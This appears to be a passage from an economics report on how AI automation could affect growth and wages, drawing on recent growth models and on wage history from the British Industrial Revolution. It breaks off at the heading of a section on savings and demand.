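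The next step separates the effect of automation from that of workers getting better at their tasks. Technology raised each worker's contribution by 2.3% a year. Automation concentrates workers on fewer tasks, and at an elasticity of 0.3, automating 1% of tasks raises their contribution by about 1.4%, so automation alone accounts for 2.4% a year. The remaining −0.1% covers workers' improvement at the tasks they still do and all other sources of productivity. This figure is less surprising given that the official data already remove the effect of more schooling. Jones and Tonetti ask how much better a graduate today would be at writing an essay without a computer than a graduate in 1950, and guess that the difference is small.

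Machines improved at their tasks at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people did at theirs. If firms had automated no more tasks after 1950, at least 87% of the productivity growth since then would not have happened. Machines would have kept improving, but at tasks that mattered less and less, while the tasks still done by people would have limited overall growth.

These results depend heavily on ChatGPT's estimates. If the true rate of automation was half the estimate, the machines' minimum lead falls from 3.6 points a year to 0.1, and the case for automation as the main source of growth largely fails. The elasticity matters less, since at 0.1 instead of 0.3, freezing automation would still have reduced productivity growth by at least 57%. The results also rest on an untested assumption that firms first automate tasks with above-average labour costs. Jones and Tonetti defend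 it with Moravec's paradox, the observation that work people find hard, such as long calculations, is often easy for machines.

### How slow an explosion could be

Jones and Tonetti then add the research feedback to their model and use it to project future growth. As machines improve, they also take over more tasks in both production and research. In one version, machines improve at the pace of the past 70 years, while in the other, all machines improve as quickly as those in the computer industry.

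| | Past pace continues | All machines improve like computers |
|---|---|---|
| Machines' yearly lead over people | 3.6 points | 9.5 points |
| Growth at the start | 2.0% | 4.2% |
| Later growth | 2.5% by 2075 | almost 10% by 2040 |
| Explosion | not within 75 years | before 2060, unless some essential tasks always need people |

If the past pace continues, income per person in 2060 is only 13% higher than it would be with constant growth. In Jones's May 2026 slides, newer simulations show nearly the same slow path but a higher fast path, on which growth reaches 13%.

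Long-run growth and capital's share of income depend on whether machines eventually do the last few tasks. If they do, growth explodes and all income goes to capital. If 3% of tasks always need people, growth eventually falls to about 0.5% a year, the rate at which Jones and Tonetti assume people improve, and capital's share falls to zero. In an intermediate case, the share of tasks that need people keeps shrinking but never reaches zero, and capital's share settles at a little over a third. If automation continues at its past pace, growth looks the same in all three cases for the next 75 years, so no one could tell from growth data over that period which case the economy was heading for.

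In the intermediate case, long-run growth depends on a single number, Φ, which measures how strongly the economy's growth feeds back into further growth. When Φ is below one,

long-run growth = Φn / (1 − Φ)

where n is population growth, here 1% a year. Jones and Tonetti calculate Φ as 0.95 at the past pace, which gives long-run growth of 19% a year after a very slow approach. A Φ of 0.90 would give 9%, and anything above one gives an explosion. The data cannot measure Φ precisely enough to tell these outcomes apart, so the model says much less about where growth ends up than about how long it takes to get there.

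### The dispute over speed

Even that delay depends on how fast machines take over tasks. The table's two columns differ mainly in how fast machines improve, and that difference moves the explosion from beyond this century to before 2060. Bayesian Investor's blog reply, *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026), disputes the model's pace of automation. By its reading, the model's fastest path reaches 13% growth by 2040, but it predicts at least 30% because it expects automation to come sooner than Jones and Tonetti allow. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) describes another growth model with bottlenecks in which an explosion is still possible if automation advances fast enough.

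Coey (2026) argues in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, a reply to an earlier draft, that past speeds may be a poor guide. In the model, new ideas raise productivity across all tasks, but inventors have the most to gain from improving the tasks that hold everything else back. The model also has no separate feedback from better AI to AI research. Finally, the model's rules for how research produces ideas come from decades when people did the research, so they may change once AI helps to search old work and choose experiments.

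Coey's point about inventors is sound in principle, but the incentive isn't new. Nursing, teaching and building have been growing more expensive relative to manufactured goods for as long as economists have written about the cost disease, and decades of strong rewards have not made them improve as fast as computers have. His point is stronger if AI can do research on physical work that human engineers found too difficult or too costly. Coey also suggests adding to the model "digital workers" whose numbers grow with investment in AI. They would loosen the limit on labour, but only in the tasks they can do. Jones and Tonetti already treat machines and people as perfect substitutes within each task, so the dispute is still about how soon AI can do the remaining tasks.

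Moll and Imas (2026), in *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, accept that AI's abilities are exploding but think economic growth above 10% in the next 10–15 years is extremely unlikely. They consider 4–5%, about twice the historical rate, a more reasonable baseline.

### Nordhaus's tests

In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2021), the Nobel laureate William Nordhaus proposed looking for early signs of a singularity, his term for growth that accelerates without limit, instead of forecasting one. He listed the changes that should appear in the data if computing were becoming a gross substitute for other inputs and pushing the economy towards a singularity. On the demand side, people should spend a rising share of their money on information goods as these get cheaper. On the supply side, productivity growth and capital's share of income should rise, the prices of capital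 goods should fall at an accelerating rate, and both capital per unit of output and information technology's share of the capital stock should grow.

Most of the tests were negative. The capital share and information technology's share of the capital stock were both rising, but so slowly that he placed any singularity many decades away. The Stanford tracker described in the previous section follows several of the same measures up to 2026, and the pattern has barely changed. The falling income share of computers also counts against a singularity, since under gross substitution it should have risen as computing power multiplied.

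Tests of this kind can detect substitution only when it shows up across the whole economy. In a model where bottlenecks disappear only at the end, growth looks ordinary until shortly before a growth explosion. A negative result is therefore good evidence that an explosion has not started, but weaker evidence that it is far off.

### Three scenarios to 2030

Korinek and colleagues model a shorter period. Their model, which the research institute of the AI company Anthropic published in September 2026, uses an elasticity of 0.5 between tasks. It lets AI take over only cognitive work and leaves out advances in robotics. They attach no probabilities to their three scenarios. Compared with an economy without AI, output in 2030 is 1.6% higher in the modest scenario, 8.3% in the substantial one and 32% in the extreme one.

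In the extreme scenario, AI does almost half of today's cognitive work by 2030, and the economy grows by 15% a year. This is compatible with the argument about bottlenecks, because a one-off gain squeezed into a few years looks like very fast growth while it lasts. If cognitive work earns a third of income and AI makes half of that work free, the formula above gives a gain of 20%, or up to 44% if the displaced workers move to other tasks. A gain of 32% lies between the two. The scenario doesn't imply that growth of 15% would continue into the 2030s without robots.

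In the extreme scenario, workers' share of income falls from 60% to 45%, and nearly one in five cognitive workers is unemployed. Wages in cognitive jobs end up 11.5% lower than they would have been without AI, while wages in all other jobs, the bottleneck jobs such as construction and electrical work, end up 34% higher.

Even in the extreme scenario, faster research raises output per worker by less than 1% by 2030, because research still needs physical work that AI cannot do. Korinek and colleagues regard this as a lower bound, since their model omits some of the feedback between research and automation.

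Output per hour has been growing at its long-run average of 2.2% a year, close to the modest scenario's path. Growth at this rate in 2026 does not rule out the other scenarios, because almost all of the difference between the scenarios appears after 2027. It does count against the faster of Jones and Tonetti's two simulations, in which growth was already 4.2% at the start.

### What would remove the bottlenecks

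Machines could remove these bottlenecks directly by learning the remaining tasks. Jones and Tonetti's examples include rewiring a renovated building, running a kindergarten class and helping a patient with dementia through a confused night. These tasks take place in unpredictable physical surroundings, so better chatbots would not be enough. Such tasks can take a long time to automate even after prototypes work. Self-driving cars completed a desert race organised by the US defence research agency DARPA in 2005, and two decades later Jones still uses them as his example of slow change.

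Firms can also redesign a product so that it no longer needs the difficult task. A horn quintet still takes two and a half hours of labour to perform, but a recording of it can reach millions of listeners with no further work from the players. A factory could build walls with the wiring already inside, so that nobody has to thread cables through a finished house. In the model's terms, changes like these raise the elasticity of substitution between tasks. Jones and Tonetti infer their value of 0.3 from studies of how firms have swapped capital for labour in the past, most of which find an elasticity below one. Korinek and colleagues note that estimates of the elasticity between tasks range from below one to above it. Neither kind of estimate can cover products not yet invented.

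A third possibility is that AI makes people faster at the bottleneck tasks without replacing them. Coey suggests that people and machines may do many of these tasks together, whereas in the model, each task is done entirely by one or the other. A nurse whose software writes up the notes, for example, can see more patients. Human work would remain essential but would limit growth less.

The kind of work left to people also affects who controls the economy. Computers can invert a matrix almost instantly, but Jones observes that people still have to decide which matrix to invert and which hypothesis to test. If such choices are the last bottleneck, people keep directing the economy as well as working in it. In Korinek and colleagues' extreme scenario, the scarce workers instead do physical jobs, and an electrician can earn a high wage while software decides which buildings to wire.

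Better machines would not remove every bottleneck. Jones and Tonetti also list professional sport, where the obstacle is that spectators want to watch people compete.

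## Wages and the demand for human work after full automation

Full automation means that machines have learned every task in production, although people may still do some of them. Most growth models predict that the labour share then falls close to zero. Total wages can still rise, because they equal the labour share multiplied by output. If output rises a hundredfold while the labour share falls from 60% to 1%, total wages rise by two thirds. Forethought's *Is labor a luxury in the long run?* (2026) compares human workers to Italians, who collectively earn far less than the rest of the world but more than they would if they were the only people on Earth.

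### A wage measured in computing power

Restrepo (2025), in *We Won’t be Missed*, models an economy in which either people or computers can do any piece of work. The amount done of each task is

X = L + Q/α

L is the human labour spent on the task, Q is the computing power (compute) spent on it, and α is the compute needed to match one worker. Restrepo defines AGI as the state in which α is finite for every task, though it may be enormous. The definition includes physical work, for which Q covers energy as well as computing. He assumes that total compute grows without limit.

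Some work is essential to growth, such as producing energy, moving goods and doing science. Restrepo calls it bottleneck work, because output cannot grow forever unless people or machines do more of it or its value rises without limit. The rest is supplementary, meaning that the economy can keep growing with a fixed amount of it and no unlimited rise in its price. His examples of supplementary work include crafts, hospitality, customer support and possibly academic economics.

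His main result follows in four steps.

1. Since compute can do every task and keeps growing, output grows without limit.
2. If only people did some bottleneck task, its value would keep rising until it paid to use compute there too. Computers therefore end up doing at least part of all bottleneck work.
3. A worker who does a task that computers also do saves α units of compute. People earn most where they save the most compute.
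4. Each unit of compute ends up producing a fixed amount of output, A. If all work is bottleneck work, total output is Y = A(Q + H), where H is the compute that all workers together save.

The wage is A multiplied by the compute that one worker saves, so it stops growing even as output continues to rise.

In a hypothetical economy, 100 workers make furniture, and output is the square root of the product of design work and carpentry. Before AGI, 50 people do each job, output is 50 and each worker earns 0.5. With AGI, one unit of compute replaces a designer and four replace a carpenter, so all 100 people move to carpentry, where they save more compute. A unit of compute produces 0.25 units of output when it is divided optimally between the two tasks, so a worker who saves four units earns 1.

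| Compute | Output | Total wages | Labour share |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50 | 50 | 100% |
| 400 | 200 | 100 | 50% |
| 4,000 | 1,100 | 100 | 9% |
| 40,000 | 10,100 | 100 | 1% |

The cap also applies to wages for supplementary work. If a computer could replace a potter for $50 an hour, no potter can earn more than that for long. People keep such work only where they already do it for less than the computer would cost. Restrepo thinks much of today's work may be supplementary, so most people could keep familiar jobs. The human sector would then employ many people but account for a tiny share of income.

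Restrepo puts the human brain at 10^16 to 10^18 operations per second (10^15 to 10^18 in a later passage), today's computers together at 10^21, and their long-run potential at 10^54. Today's computers therefore match between a thousand and a million brains, far fewer than the eight billion people alive. For people's share of the combined computing power of brains and machines to fall below 1%, the machines' total would have to grow roughly a millionfold to a billionfold. If it doubled every ten months, as the stock of Nvidia chips has been doing, that would take about 16 to 25 years. This assumes software as efficient as the brain, and it would take longer if the software needed more compute.

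### What full automation does to today's wages

Restrepo also argues that workers as a group cannot end up poorer than they were before AGI. Suppose a representative group of them moved to a zone without AI, where they produced as people did before and earned the old wages. If those wages were higher than wages outside the zone, the move would raise total output. But Restrepo assumes that competitive markets already maximise output, so wages outside must be at least as high as the old ones.

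Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025), in *Discussion*, a reply to Restrepo, object that this compares full automation with no automation, whereas today's economy is partly automated. In the furniture economy, suppose compute can do design, but nobody has worked out how to automate carpentry by the time compute reaches 40,000. Output is 2,000, and carpenters earn 10 each because their work has become so scarce. When somebody automates carpentry, output jumps to 10,100 and the wage falls to 1. That is twice the wage before AGI, but 90% less than carpenters earned just before carpentry was automated.

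In Restrepo's model, if algorithms limit automation, wages can jump up or down, and workers lose their scarcity premium once computers can do the last of their tasks. If a shortage of compute limits automation, wages change gradually and total wages rise throughout. Trammell and Korinek describe a calibrated model by Korinek and Suh in which wages rise and then fall to a low level, but they warn that the fall depends on exactly how the transition unfolds.

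Thompson and colleagues doubt that compute will grow as smoothly as Restrepo assumes. Adjusted for quality, microprocessor prices fell by 48% a year between 1994 and 2004, but by only 8% a year between 2008 and 2013. They also cite an analysis which found that, even if the cost of automation halved every year, people would remain cheaper for decades at many tasks that computer vision could already do. Slower progress would give workers more years of high bottleneck wages, but it wouldn't change the eventual outcome unless compute stopped growing altogether, which Thompson and colleagues consider possible. Better algorithms can also substitute for better chips. By their figures, algorithmic improvements to language models from 2014 to 2023 were worth a 22,000-fold increase in compute.

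### A physical task that machines never learn

*Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (Bara, 2025), a short preprint, changes Restrepo's assumption so that at least one essential physical task can never be automated, however much compute is available. Labour's share of income then settles at a positive constant. If carpentry were such a task in the furniture economy, where design and carpentry have equal weight, workers would receive half of all income for ever, and wages would keep rising with the square root of compute.

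The constant share requires a Cobb-Douglas production function. At Jones and Tonetti's elasticity of 0.3, the human sector would instead end up with nearly all income, but the economy would grow slowly.

If automating the physical task takes a very large but finite amount of compute, the labour share still goes to zero, only later. In Bara's numerical example, compute grows by about 22% a year and physical work needs ten million times as much compute as cognitive work. Computers can do all the cognitive work after 11.5 years and all the physical work after 92. In between, labour's share stays near 50%.

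A ten-millionfold gap is the top of the range that Bara's sources imply. A hundredfold gap, the bottom of the range, would shorten the wait to about 35 years. Even the ten-millionfold gap would close in about 22 years if compute doubled every ten months. Bara also gives no evidence that there is any physical task machines will never be able to do. Human bodies already do all of these tasks, so the laws of physics allow it. The claim that a human sector will have a large share of income for some decades is therefore much easier to defend than the claim that it will have one permanently.

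### Comparative advantage

A common answer to fears about wages is comparative advantage, the principle that two parties can gain from trade even when one of them is better at everything. Suppose a machine can write 100 letters or cook 20 meals in an hour, while a person can write one letter or cook two meals. The machine gives up five letters for each meal it cooks, but the person gives up only half a letter, so the person should cook. An hour of the person's cooking saves the machine six minutes, enough time to write ten letters, whereas the person could have written only one letter in that hour.

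Machines may not leave cooking to people. In *We Wont Be Missed*, the slides for his paper, Restrepo imagines AI making all the bread and people all the wine. As compute grew, bread would multiply while wine stayed scarce, and at some point it would make sense to use AI for wine too. When one trading partner is big enough, it makes both goods and its costs set the price. In the cooking example, a meal then sells for five letters, and an hour of human cooking earns exactly six minutes of machine time.

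Suppose a person can cook two meals an hour and a machine can cook twenty. The person's wage would then be a tenth of the machine's rental price, or $30 an hour if the machine rents for $300 and $1 if it rents for $10. A low wage in dollars might not matter, since machine-cooked meals would be cheaper too, and the person could still cook two meals an hour. But cooking requires a kitchen and ingredients, and growing the ingredients requires land. If a data centre's owner can pay more for the land than the crops are worth, the person may not be able to afford to cook at all.

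Comparative advantage guarantees only that people who trade do at least as well as they would without trading, so people who would go hungry without trade could still go hungry with it. *What will remain for people to do* correctly lists comparative advantage among the reasons some tasks would still go to people in a world with AGI. The human sector would therefore survive, but the principle sets no minimum for its share of output or its wages.

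### Better robots and scarcer land

Trammell and Korinek describe two ways in which wages could fall. In one, investors move capital away from equipment that helps people work. Suppose robots and human lorry drivers both deliver goods. Investors buy robots or lorries, whichever earn more, so the last lorry bought has to earn as much as the last robot. When robots improve, the least profitable lorries are no longer worth replacing. Drivers then have fewer lorries to share, and each delivers less.

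If equipment earns a third of the income in the human sector, doubling the productivity of robots cuts equipment per worker by 65% and both wages and the sector's output by 29%. To prevent this decline, the technology that people work with has to improve at least half as fast as the robots. Trammell and Korinek use the term "labour-depleting" for robot progress that shrinks the human sector in this way. Adding more robots of the same quality doesn't change wages.

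This also weakens the argument about a zone without AI. Its workers would need lorries, but investors would earn more by using robots instead. Workers who owned their own lorries could carry on. Restrepo accepts that his argument can fail if output depends on scarce inputs other than compute and labour, though he says the total income from wages and those inputs would still rise.

The other way wages could fall is through competition for land. If machines are perfect substitutes for people, adding more of them to a fixed amount of land lowers the wage just as a huge inflow of workers would. How fast the wage falls depends on land's share of income in the Cobb-Douglas formula from earlier in the report. If that share is 5%, the machines' total capacity has to multiply about a millionfold before wages halve, whereas a 32-fold increase is enough if it is 20%.

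Wages measured in goods understate the danger. In the 5% case, by the time the wage has halved, output and the rent on each acre have risen about 500,000-fold. An hour's pay then rents about a millionth of the land it once did. People could get by with less land by living in towers and eating food from indoor farms, but a human sector that needs much space would find it hard to survive. People who own land would be much better off than those who rent it.

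Combining these cases gives four outcomes. They assume that capital keeps growing and that new technology mostly improves machines.

| | People and machines are close but imperfect substitutes | People and machines are perfect substitutes |
|---|---|---|
| Land is not a constraint | Wages rise rapidly | Wages stagnate |
| Land is scarce | Wages may rise or fall | Wages fall towards zero |

When land is scarce and machines are imperfect substitutes for people, Trammell and Korinek's equation implies that wages rise if the elasticity of substitution is below one divided by land's share. If that share is 5%, the limit is 20, so wages would rise even if people were only slightly different from machines. The limit falls to 5 at a 20% share and 2 at a 50% share.

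### Services that people want from people

The most durable difference between human and AI workers may be that customers sometimes want a person. Trammell and Korinek report Korinek's conjecture that demand for people will last in childcare and other services built on human connection, in sport and the arts, in religious services, and in making the final judgment about which values AI should follow. That final role would matter even if it employed few people, because people would still make important decisions.

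Restrepo thinks that enough compute could make up for a missing human touch. He doubts that many patients would insist on a human therapist if an AI one were always available, knew them perfectly and never tired. Thompson and colleagues, like Jones and Tonetti, make an exception for sport. But Thompson and colleagues add that output can grow without limit even if machines don't replace athletes, as long as machines can do some set of tasks whose expansion allows such growth.

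In his slides, Restrepo doubts that cultural work can become a bottleneck, since cultures differ in what they value. His example is the American football star Tom Brady, who would have earned little in Colombia. Even if everyone came to value one art form above all else, only a few people would earn rising wages from it.

Imas is more optimistic in *What will be scarce?*. On the Dwarkesh Podcast, he defined the "relational sector" as the goods and services whose value depends partly on human involvement. He includes teaching, nursing, therapy and hospitality as well as crafts and art. One of his examples is Starbucks, which automated more of its coffee-making to cut costs, decided this had been a mistake, and began hiring more baristas for each store.

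Imas's main evidence comes from a 2021 paper in *Econometrica* by Diego Comin, Danial Lashkari and Martí Mestieri on how economies shift from farming to manufacturing and then to services. About 40% of American workers farmed in 1900, compared with less than 2% today. One explanation for the shift is that services have become relatively more expensive, which is known as Baumol's cost disease, and another is that people want different things as they get richer. Imas says the paper attributes over 75% of the historical shift to rising incomes and about a quarter to changing prices. If that pattern continues, AI would push spending towards whatever people want more of as they get richer, even if it made every sector equally cheap.

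The estimate is good evidence that spending changes as people get richer, but much weaker evidence that they will pay for human labour. For most of the period it covers, only people could teach a class or nurse a patient. A family that spent more on nursing may have wanted better care, and might have accepted it from a machine. Imas also notes that the richest fifth of American households spend 4.3 times as much in total as the poorest fifth, and that the ratio is much higher for restaurant meals, entertainment and education. These figures have the same weakness, since households had few automated alternatives.

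Imas's experiments come closer to testing the preference itself. He and Graelin Mandel asked people to bid for art prints, and varied how much AI had contributed and whether the print was unique. Being the only copy added 44% to the value of human-made work but 21% to the value of AI-generated work. In experiments with Kristof Madarasz, people's willingness to pay for a product roughly doubled when they learned that others would be randomly excluded from having it. So people value exclusivity, and AI involvement seems to reduce it. It is uncertain whether this applies to nursing, because few patients choose a nurse based on exclusivity.

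The labour share can stay high without a strong preference for human work. Forethought gives an example in which consumers get up to ten units of satisfaction from machine-made goods and at most one from human services, with each extra purchase adding less. If human services stay at one unit per person, labour earns about 9% of spending when there is one unit of machine-made goods, 52% when there are five and 99% when there are ten. Labour's share rises because people have so many machine-made goods that more of them are almost worthless.

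Forethought nevertheless expects the labour share to approach zero. Natural beaches and historical artefacts are also scarce, so they may absorb spending that would otherwise go to human work. Rival armies and rival law firms try to outdo each other, which can keep demand for machines high however many there are. Some people may always want more of certain goods that machines provide, such as extra years of life.

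Human services also take up the customer's time. Someone who spends an evening at a human-written play misses machine-made entertainment that may be far better in every respect except that no human made it. Many people already prefer a driverless taxi to one with a driver. If machine-made experiences become good enough, people might decline the human version even when it is free, and wages could then fall to zero along with the labour share.

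The most clearly human-centred industries are small today. Forethought reports that arts, entertainment and recreation make up 1.1% of US output, slightly less than mining, and that their wages come to less than 0.6%. Including childcare, teaching and nursing would make the sector much larger, but in those jobs it is harder to separate demand for a person from demand for the service.

Reinvestment also limits spending on human services. These services are consumption, while machines can build other machines, so an economy that reinvests 80% of its output can spend at most 20% of it on human services. The faster an AI-driven economy grows by reinvesting, the smaller its human sector has to be as a share of output, though perhaps not in absolute size.

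Imas makes a narrower claim than some other optimists. He accepts that labour's share of income may fall, and argues only that the relational sector will remain a substantial part of rich economies. He is more worried about developing countries, which have grown by making standard goods for rich ones and may lack the income to pay for one another's services. Demand in rich countries also depends on customers having income. If most income there comes from owning machines, the size of the relational sector will depend on how many people own them, because a few thousand billionaires can use only a limited amount of teaching and live entertainment.

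## How workers fared in earlier mechanisation

In theory, wages can either rise or fall as machines take over work, so it helps to look at past cases. The longest record comes from Britain, where spinning machines, improved steam engines and power looms spread from the 1770s. Wages there eventually rose along with output, but for decades most workers gained little, and some lost their livelihoods.

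### The British wage lag

In *Engels' pause*, Allen (2009) found that output per worker rose by 46% between 1780 and 1840, while real wages (wages adjusted for the cost of living) rose by only 12%. He named this gap after Friedrich Engels, who in the 1840s described industrialists growing rich while their workers stayed poor. Over the next 60 years, real wages rose faster than output per worker, by 123% compared with 90%.

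Output per worker and wages grew by similar amounts over the whole 120 years, about 2.8-fold and 2.5-fold respectively. But in Allen's figures, real wages did not grow between 1800 and 1830, so a labourer who started work at 15 in 1800 was 45 before the average wage began to rise.

Allen attributes the lag to a shortage of capital. New technology made each worker more productive, but workers also needed machines, buildings and housing in the growing towns, and these were slow to accumulate. The flexible production function from the start of the report can illustrate this, using an elasticity of 0.5, a weight on capital of one third and a fixed number of workers.

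| | Output | Labour share | Total wages |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 1.00 | 67% | 0.67 |
| Technology doubles each worker's effective labour | 1.50 | 50% | 0.75 |
| Capital then doubles too | 2.00 | 67% | 1.33 |

In the second row, output has risen by 50% and wages by 12.5%, much as in Allen's data. Most of the gain goes to the owners of capital because capital is now the scarce input. In Britain the profit rate rose from about 10% in the late eighteenth century to over 20% by the middle of the nineteenth. Household budgets suggest that workers on average saved nothing, so investment came out of profits and rents. By about 1850 enough capital had accumulated for wages to begin rising with productivity.

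This recovery depended on capital and labour being gross complements. Allen estimates an elasticity of substitution between them of about 0.2 for 1810, which is even lower than in the example. If machines had been gross substitutes for workers, further investment would have reduced labour's share instead of restoring it.

Population growth is a rival explanation for why wages lagged behind output. When Allen removes it from his simulation, the lag almost disappears. *Considering the Counterfactual* (2021) estimates that the economy could support population growth of 0.4% a year at constant wages before 1760, and 1.5% afterwards. It attributes the very slow growth of real wages largely to surges in population. If so, industrialisation protected workers from a much worse outcome, and the wage lag is weak evidence that machines hurt them.

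### The dispute over the wage series

Some historians doubt that wages lagged much. *Slow Real Wage Growth During the Industrial Revolution* (Crafts, 2020) corrects Allen's figure for growth in output per worker from 46% to 39% and lists four estimates of real earnings growth between 1780 and 1840. Charles Feinstein's series gives 12%, Allen's revision of it 18%, a series by Jane Humphries and Jacob Weisdorf 35%, and one by Gregory Clark 46.5%. Clark's figure would mean that wages outpaced output.

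Much of the disagreement comes from assumptions about how many days people worked in a year, since most surviving records give only a day's pay. *Unreal wages?* (Humphries and Weisdorf, 2018) avoids these assumptions by using 6,800 payments to workers hired by the year. Many of these workers also received food and lodging, which the study values at the price of a standard basket of goods. The resulting incomes follow output much more closely than the older series.

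However, Humphries and Weisdorf also calculate that the working year lengthened from under 150 days in the Middle Ages to well over 300 during the Industrial Revolution. Part of the rise in yearly income was therefore pay for extra days of work rather than a share of the gains from machinery.

Crafts keeps the pessimistic wage data but separates two questions that Allen had to answer with one series: what wages could buy, and what share of national income went to labour. The first depends on the prices workers paid, mostly for food and rent. The second depends on wages relative to the prices of everything the economy produced, including cotton cloth, which was getting much cheaper. Between 1770 and 1840, output per worker rose by 44%, while wages rose by 27% relative to the prices of what workers bought and by 40% relative to the prices of what the economy produced.

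By this calculation, labour's share rose from 56% in 1800 to 60% in 1860, whereas Allen estimates that it fell to 44%. Profits still took a growing share, but at the expense of landowners, whose share fell from 22% in 1770 to under 9% in 1860. Crafts concludes that wages grew slowly mainly because productivity grew slowly. Steam added only about 0.02 percentage points a year to the growth of output per worker before 1830, and its largest contribution came after 1850.

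The evidence that living standards stagnated is stronger than the evidence that machines reduced labour's share of income. Even in Crafts's table, the purchasing power of wages rose by only 14% in the 60 years to 1830. Allen replied to Clark that Clark's own wage series also shows a pause, though a milder one, and Crafts sees no good reason to prefer the optimistic series.

### Hand-loom weavers

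Averages don't show what happened to particular trades. *Learning from Ricardo and Thompson* (Acemoglu and Johnson, 2024) reports that spinning 100 pounds of cotton took more than 50,000 hours of work in the early 1700s, and that machines had cut this to 300 hours by about 1795. Yarn became cheap and plentiful, but people still had to weave it on hand looms, so weaving became the bottleneck. The number of hand-loom weavers rose from 37,000 in 1780 to 240,000 in 1820, and their weekly pay rose from 75 pence in 1770 to 276 pence in 1805.

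High pay also made it more profitable to replace hand-loom weavers. Early power looms were inefficient and would have lost money competing with weavers on 1770 wages. Allen (2017), in *The Hand-Loom Weaver and the Power Loom*, argues that because weavers were well paid, manufacturers could profitably use cruder machines, which brought the power loom into commercial use sooner. Its share of cotton cloth rose from 5% around 1815 to 95% around 1845. Weavers' pay was back to 75 pence by 1830, and by 1850 only 43,000 weavers remained.

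The power loom was probably not the only cause of the fall in hand-loom weavers' wages. Acemoglu and Johnson report that weavers' real wages more than halved between 1806 and 1820, when power looms still made little of the cloth. Weaving was easy to learn and needed little equipment, so newcomers kept arriving even as pay fell. When power looms took over, they removed most of the skill's remaining value. Factories hired fewer people to run them than had worked at hand looms, and paid them less than weavers had earned in the good years.

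The weavers' experience suggests that the high wages for bottleneck jobs such as electrical work in Korinek and colleagues' extreme scenario may not last. Around 1805, weavers also earned high wages because machines could do the neighbouring task, and those wages gave inventors a reason to automate weaving too.

### New kinds of work

Displaced workers can recover if the economy creates tasks that machines cannot yet do. Many hand spinners became weavers, which is partly why economists of the time expected machinery to be harmless. When weaving was mechanised too, the weavers had no comparable trade to move into. Acemoglu and Johnson argue that new tasks did not become widespread until after about 1850, and that until then workers had little power to demand a share of the gains because they could not legally bargain together.

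Crafts thinks new work arrived sooner. The share of families in lower-middle-class occupations rose from 8.6% in 1798 to 15.4% in 1846. This is consistent with the weavers' experience, because a new clerk's job in London did little for a middle-aged weaver in Lancashire.

In the best-known measure of new work, *New Frontiers*, David Autor, Caroline Chin and colleagues (2024) estimated that about 60% of US workers in 2018 had job titles that did not exist in 1940. They compared successive editions of a Census Bureau index of the titles people write on their census forms, and identified those added since the previous edition, such as mental-health counsellor and wind turbine technician. The 60% is an estimate because the census does not publish how many people hold each title.

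They also matched patents to occupations, separating inventions that could do an occupation's tasks from those that extended what its workers could produce. New job titles appeared mainly where the second kind was common. Automation reduced demand for workers more after 1980 than before, while the boost from complementary inventions did not grow to match. New work has been plentiful, but the data are no guarantee that it will keep pace with automation.

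### Rising wages with a falling labour share

Wages can rise even as labour's share of income falls (see the previous section). Autor and Kausik (2026) argue in *Resolving the automation paradox* that the fall itself has helped raise US wages. They attribute about 16% of US real wage growth between 1954 and 2019 to the falling labour share, and most of the rest to better technology and more capital per worker.

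Autor and Kausik argue that when workers work with a lot of capital, shifting tasks to machines raises output by more than enough to offset labour's smaller share. They fit a production function to US data and find that a 1% fall in the labour share raises wages by about 2.4%. This result assumes competitive markets, constant returns to scale (doubling all inputs doubles output) and a labour share that fell because of innovation or investment. If it fell because firms gained market power, they would expect wages to fall too.

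There is also a problem with the formula. When the elasticity of substitution is one, a 1% rise in the labour share changes wages by

1 − λ ln k per cent

where λ is the labour share and k is capital per hour worked. With λ at 0.6 and $200 of capital per hour, the result is −2.2, so a lower labour share raises wages. Now count the same capital in thousands of dollars. k becomes 0.2 and the result becomes +2.0, so a lower labour share reduces wages, although nothing about the economy has changed. Autor and Kausik's fitted elasticity is 0.92, close enough to one that the same problem may affect their estimate. The 16% figure should carry little weight until somebody shows that it survives a change of units.

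An average wage that includes benefits and top salaries can rise while a typical worker gains little. Allen (2021), in *Technical change, globalisation and the labour market*, describes average real wages as flat in Britain and the United States since the 1970s, as they were in Britain from 1770 to 1840.

### Leontief's horses

In 1983 the Nobel laureate Wassily Leontief expected people to lose their place as the most important input to production, as horses had when farmers bought tractors.

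For most of the nineteenth century, machines raised demand for horses. Erik Brynjolfsson and Andrew McAfee (2015), in *Will Humans Go the Way of Horses?*, note that the number of horses and mules in the United States grew sixfold between 1840 and 1900, to more than 21 million. Railways and telegraphs spread over the same decades, but horses still had to cart goods to and from the station. The number of animals kept rising until the 1910s. Then engines became good enough to pull carts and ploughs, and by 1960 only about 3 million animals were left.

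Clark, who compiled the most optimistic of the British wage series, points out in *A Farewell to Alms* (2007) that there was always some wage at which horses could have stayed in work. By the 1920s that wage no longer covered their feed. This illustrates the previous section's point that comparative advantage sets no minimum for wages.

People differ from horses in at least three ways that matter here. They can own property, so a person whose labour is worthless could still live on income from machines. They can vote for taxes and transfers, and a later section examines whether they would keep that power if the economy no longer needed their work. They can also learn new occupations, so the children of weavers could become railway clerks.

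These differences give less protection than they seem to. British workers had the legal right to own capital during the wage lag, but most earned too little to save. Most of the weavers had no vote to protect them. The ability to learn has been the most reliable protection so far, and the protection AGI would most directly weaken.

### When machines can also learn the new tasks

The machines of the Industrial Revolution each did a narrow range of tasks. A power loom could not keep the mill's accounts or repair itself, so as mills multiplied, they needed more clerks and mechanics. An AI system that learns as readily as a person could do newly created jobs from the start, so even hundreds of new occupations might employ hardly anyone.

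For this reason, two centuries of recovering wages are weak evidence about the effects of full automation. A forecaster in 1900 could have correctly cited 60 years of rising demand for horses in the age of steam and still missed the coming decline. The record is a better guide to partial automation, where people still have an advantage in some tasks. It suggests that average wages can recover, but that recovery may take longer than a working life, and that a well-paid bottleneck trade can collapse within a generation.

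In 1819 the economist David Ricardo told the House of Commons that machinery did not reduce the demand for labour, which fitted the history of spinning. By 1821, after the weavers' troubles had reached Parliament, he had changed his position, writing in a letter that if machines could do all the work that labour does, there would be no demand for labour. Machines cannot yet do all that work. An early sign that AI was approaching that point would be new occupations in which software did most of the work from the start.

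## Savings and demand in an economy with few wage earners

Wages fund much of what people buy and part of what they save. Firms need savings to finance new machines and customers to buy what the machines make. An AI-driven economy that impoverished its workers might run short of both, which would undermine its own growth.

### When automation pays for itself

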